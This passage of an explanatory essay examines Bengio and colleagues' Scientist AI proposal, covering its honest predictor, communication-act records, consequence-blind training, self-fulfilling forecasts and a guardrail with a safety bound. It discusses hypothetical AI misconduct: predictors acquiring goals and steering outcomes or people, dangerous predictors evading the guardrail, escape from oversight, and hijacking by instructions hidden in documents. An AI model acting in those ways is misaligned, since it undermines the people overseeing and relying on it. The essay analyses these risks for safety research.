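Consequences for the person explain more of the European rules. The same summary can be high-risk when a judge uses it to decide a case and unregulated when it goes into a press release. The MHRA also considers consequences, but it judges them largely by the maker's stated purpose and how the product works. This is practical because officials can examine a product's instructions and advertising before anyone uses it. But a summary can affect treatment whatever its maker intended, as some of the errors in GPT-4's clinical notes could have done.

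Ease of checking matters most in the American rule. The British rule also relies on clinicians to check, but the MHRA does not require the software to show which words a summary is based on in any of its examples of products that are not devices. This may not matter much for the nurse's own note, because she can correct "visit arranged" from memory if she reads the line before it goes into the record. Checking is harder for a doctor who approves thirty summaries at the end of a clinic, and the joint letter asks hospitals to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

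Review also can't catch a fault that shows only across many cases, such as Gemma's vaguer descriptions of women's needs. If the Dublin office used a model with that fault, the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply only if the summaries materially influenced its decisions about care. The company that sold the software would have made that judgment itself, before the office processed any applications.

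## Making AI safe by removing goals instead of inference

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that a useful AI system has to infer. He wants to build one that infers as well as possible but has no preference about what happens as a result. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this system a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which produces theories to explain its data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. It could help with scientific research, check the actions of riskier AI agents, and help people build more intelligent AI safely. Its explanations would be summaries that a person could question further, so Armstrong's worry about who judges the summary also applies.

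### A predictor that also reasons

The formal version followed in July 2026. Its main component is a Predictor, Q(y | x), which takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability that y is true. If x is "a nurse asked for a visit on Tuesday" and y is "the visit took place", Q might return 0.6. Bengio and colleagues want Q to come as close as possible to

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is a prior that favours simple explanations, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. Pₙ is the posterior, the probability of y after updating the prior on those records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it estimates Pₙ without taking into account the consequences of its answers. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the records may be incomplete or the prior may be poor.

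The Predictor can answer at once or reason first. To reason, it uses a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. Q estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages the answers that follow from several sets of statements. If asked whether Mrs Okafor will take her tablets tomorrow, it might consider whether nausea, an empty packet or forgetting could stop her. Because the system reasons in this way, its safety can't come from avoiding inference.

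### Recording what people said

Before training, a program has to convert the raw sources into records, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a source said something, and where and when, but not whether it is true. Most sources become communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society's website said so in 2025. Q can treat this record as true and still assign the claim a probability near zero.

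The nurse's note would become four communication acts, each labelled with her name, the clinic and the time. Whenever a record reports a claim, the system also has to consider whether the claim is true, because its truth could explain why somebody made it.

| Communication act | Claim for Q to assess |
|---|---|
| The nurse said, "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets again." | Mrs Okafor missed her tablets, and not for the first time |
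| The nurse said, "Her daughter rang." | The daughter rang |
| The nurse said, "She said she can't manage the stairs." | Somebody said that she, or somebody else, can't manage the stairs |
| The nurse said, "I've asked for a visit on Tuesday." | The nurse has asked for a visit |

These records don't present anything the nurse said as fact. "Poor mobility" can't enter the data as a fact about Mrs Okafor, and "visit arranged" is supported only by a request. The format keeps the distinction between asserting something and only reporting it, which De Santis and colleagues found models missing. It may also give some protection against hijacking, because the system stores an instruction hidden in a patient's letter as part of the letter's contents, not as an order.

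The records don't make clear who "she" is. Bengio and colleagues require Q to have "semantic coverage", meaning it must not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data do. Suppose Q gives each woman a probability of 0.5 of being the "she" who, according to the nurse, can't manage the stairs. Suppose it also gives Mrs Okafor a probability of 0.9 of having trouble with stairs if the sentence is about her, and 0.3 if it is about her daughter. The overall probability that she has trouble with stairs is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is better than writing "poor mobility" because it keeps the uncertainty, but Q has to interpret the note to calculate it.

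### Whether the conversion needs interpretation

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the conversion but give no algorithm, so nobody can yet check how much interpretation it would involve. The least interpretive version would be a fixed rule that quotes every file whole and adds its source and date, which requires no understanding of the contents. The system would still have to work out later which claims the quoted words make. It may be better to interpret them at that stage, because Q can represent uncertainty as a probability and a record can't.

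Some examples in the 2026 paper go beyond quotation. Bengio and colleagues convert the sentence "Red is the best color" into two statements. The first is that Yoshua Bengio said it, and the second is "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", which follows only if he meant it.

Sorting records into the two kinds also takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although astronomers established it by reasoning from many observations. In the clinic, a blood pressure reading sent straight from the monitor would be a factual observation, but the same reading in the nurse's note would be a communication act, because the nurse might have misread the screen.

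A record can also contain the wrong words. If a speech recogniser writes "can't" where the nurse said "can", the record of what she said is false, but the mathematics treats every record in Dₙ as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking the data and withholding more answers where it matters. The clinic could instead record that a particular recogniser produced the word "can't" from a particular file. This counts as a factual observation because it reports the output of a computation, and it is true whatever the nurse said. Q would then have to infer her words, allowing for the recogniser's mistakes.

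### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could still acquire a goal if its training rewarded answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The rule also applies to choosing which version to keep. A clinic that kept "visit arranged" because staff queried it less often would break the rule. The common practice of training language models on people's ratings would also break it, because it rewards an answer for its effect on the rater.

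The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. It can estimate how likely Mrs Okafor is to get a visit if somebody rings tomorrow. Training can penalise the Predictor for a poor estimate, but not for leading to an outcome that somebody disliked.

Bengio and colleagues also express this rule as a symmetry. Suppose two futures looked equally likely before the system gave any answers, and their labels are swapped. Training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way. If training favours one of them, it must be responding to which future comes about.

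Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where the published prediction affects the odds of each move. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because if it pulls towards +5 on one side, it has to pull equally towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. They require the symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor along the way, because an imperfect predictor will make lopsided errors.

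### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect its own accuracy even if nobody wants it to. Suppose the system announces a probability q that Mrs Okafor will get her visit. The higher q is, the less her colleagues chase the visit, so assume the true chance is 0.9 − 0.6q. One option in the 2025 proposal was to answer as if the system didn't exist or couldn't affect anything. Here the system would announce 0.9, but once her colleagues read that, the true chance would fall to 0.36.

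The 2026 version looks for an answer that remains correct after people hear it:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The "do" means that Q treats the announcement as an action and works out its effects. In this example, q = 0.9 − 0.6q, so q is about 0.56.

Some questions have several such answers. A forecast of a drug shortage may cause panic buying and come true, while a forecast of normal supplies may keep people calm and also come true. Choosing between them means choosing what happens. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it could choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. The system as a whole then has a preference, which people wrote into its rules.

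### The guardrail and the safety bound

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which can withhold an answer. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two probabilities using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. If releasing an answer raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 on this increase would withhold the answer.

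Since the guardrail relies on Q, a predictor that underestimates harm can get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. They prove this bound:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

- **R** is a measure of how rare dangerous predictors are before training. Group all the randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from Pₙ. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group.
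- **C** is the most that training can multiply that share within any group.

Suppose that, at every level of error, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by 100 million, the limit would be 10%.

The proof takes only a few lines once we assume C exists, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind, such as escaping human oversight, require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because nothing in training encourages those errors. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough.

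Their example for R is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. If the guardrail has a 1% chance of missing the danger at each moment, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in trained models often share a cause. Gemma consistently described women's needs more vaguely than men's across hundreds of records, and nobody has suggested that it had a goal. If a single blind spot caused the guardrail to miss the danger every time, the chance of missing all 10,000 could be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

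In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the errors that make them dangerous barely affect the training score. They also give a simpler result that doesn't rely on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, Q approaches Pₙ, and the system becomes as safe as the ideal predictor behind its guardrail. But this result doesn't guarantee the safety of the predictors that training produces along the way.

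### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers harm from the Predictor's own misalignment, but not harm by people who deliberately misuse its honest answers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that somebody could also remove the guardrail, and that he now thinks a small group is more likely to seize power with AI than people are to lose control of it by accident.

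The bound also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it leaves out most of what can go wrong with the nurse's note. A single misread pronoun can send the visiting team to help the wrong woman, without any coordinated pattern of errors. Even a perfect match with Pₙ doesn't protect against a hazard that the records don't reveal.

The guardrail also relies on it being safer to withhold an answer than to give one. That is usually true for a question about building a weapon. But Mrs Okafor may go without help if a colleague asks whether she needs somebody today and the system withholds its answer. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

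Another gap is that the model may know things it can't or doesn't express, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, conceding that beliefs might remain in the network in a form that the Explainer can't put into words. They also leave the safety of interacting predictors, and of agents built around a predictor, for later work.

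### Competition from agents

That last omission matters because customers want agents. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that, in theory, very capable AI need not be an agent. But like Gwern, they expect the pressure to save on human oversight to push developers towards autonomy, and they think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents.

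They also doubt that a question-answering system is free of agency, because it acts on the world through text. If its goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to get people to ask easier questions. The Scientist AI's training addresses this directly by rewarding the Predictor for matching a posterior based on fixed data, so making future events more predictable does not increase its reward. Developers may add later events to the data for a new model, but they may not select a model because it caused those events.

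On competition, Bengio and colleagues reply that the part of the system that acts can be separate from the part that has to be honest. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and gather information, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. They allow tools that reduce error on the current question, as long as using them doesn't train the Predictor to influence the world.

In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio went further and proposed asking the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then using the answers to decide what to do. This would turn the Predictor into the core of an agent, which he believes the same kind of mathematics can show is safe. The paper published three months later doesn't include that proof. The agent would also have a goal again, though an explicit one that people would have to state well.

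*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, also points out that a non-agentic system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. A guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if Q detects the danger. The post also argues that a system that can't act will fall behind those that can explore, and can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. This seems too strong, because the system can learn from records of other people's experiments, such as randomised drug trials. It would still depend on people to run the experiments it needs, which could be a serious handicap in new fields.

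The remaining worry in the post is that training on human writing will produce a model that can play a malicious character. Communication acts are meant to prevent this by having the model explain a character's words rather than imitate them, but experiments are needed to show whether they do. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, another LessWrong post about the proposal, suggests that errors in the system's model of the world could have the same effect as a lasting goal. For instance, a predictor that always underestimated a drug's side effects would keep steering doctors towards the drug, just as a system with the goal of promoting it would.

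No results from a trained Scientist AI appear to have come out by early December 2026. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop it, announced on 27 July that it would train and test the main components at scale using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while matching the leading models would cost billions. Wiblin also reports that critics worry the system will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee that this one will work.

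### Checking for inference and checking for goals

A clinic can confirm that a sentence-copying program makes no inferences by reading its code, but such programs leave out most of what the clinic wants.

A system can be useful without having goals, but the absence of goals is much harder to confirm. "Visit arranged" looks the same whether a model guessed it or chose it to stop colleagues from asking. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetry condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, so an inspector would have to look at how developers trained the system. With access to the code and logs, the inspector could check that the data stayed fixed and that no reward depended on what happened after an answer.

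Some of the relevant decisions would not be in the code. If a company offers two predictors and withdraws the one whose answers annoy customers, it has selected the other for its effect on people. An inspector would need to know why the company kept each version, as well as how it trained them.

A clean training history shows that nobody rewarded a goal, but one could still have developed. The bound is supposed to address that possibility, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

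Most language models that clinics could use today would fail both checks. They infer when they summarise, and their developers have usually trained them on people's ratings, which the Scientist AI's rules forbid.
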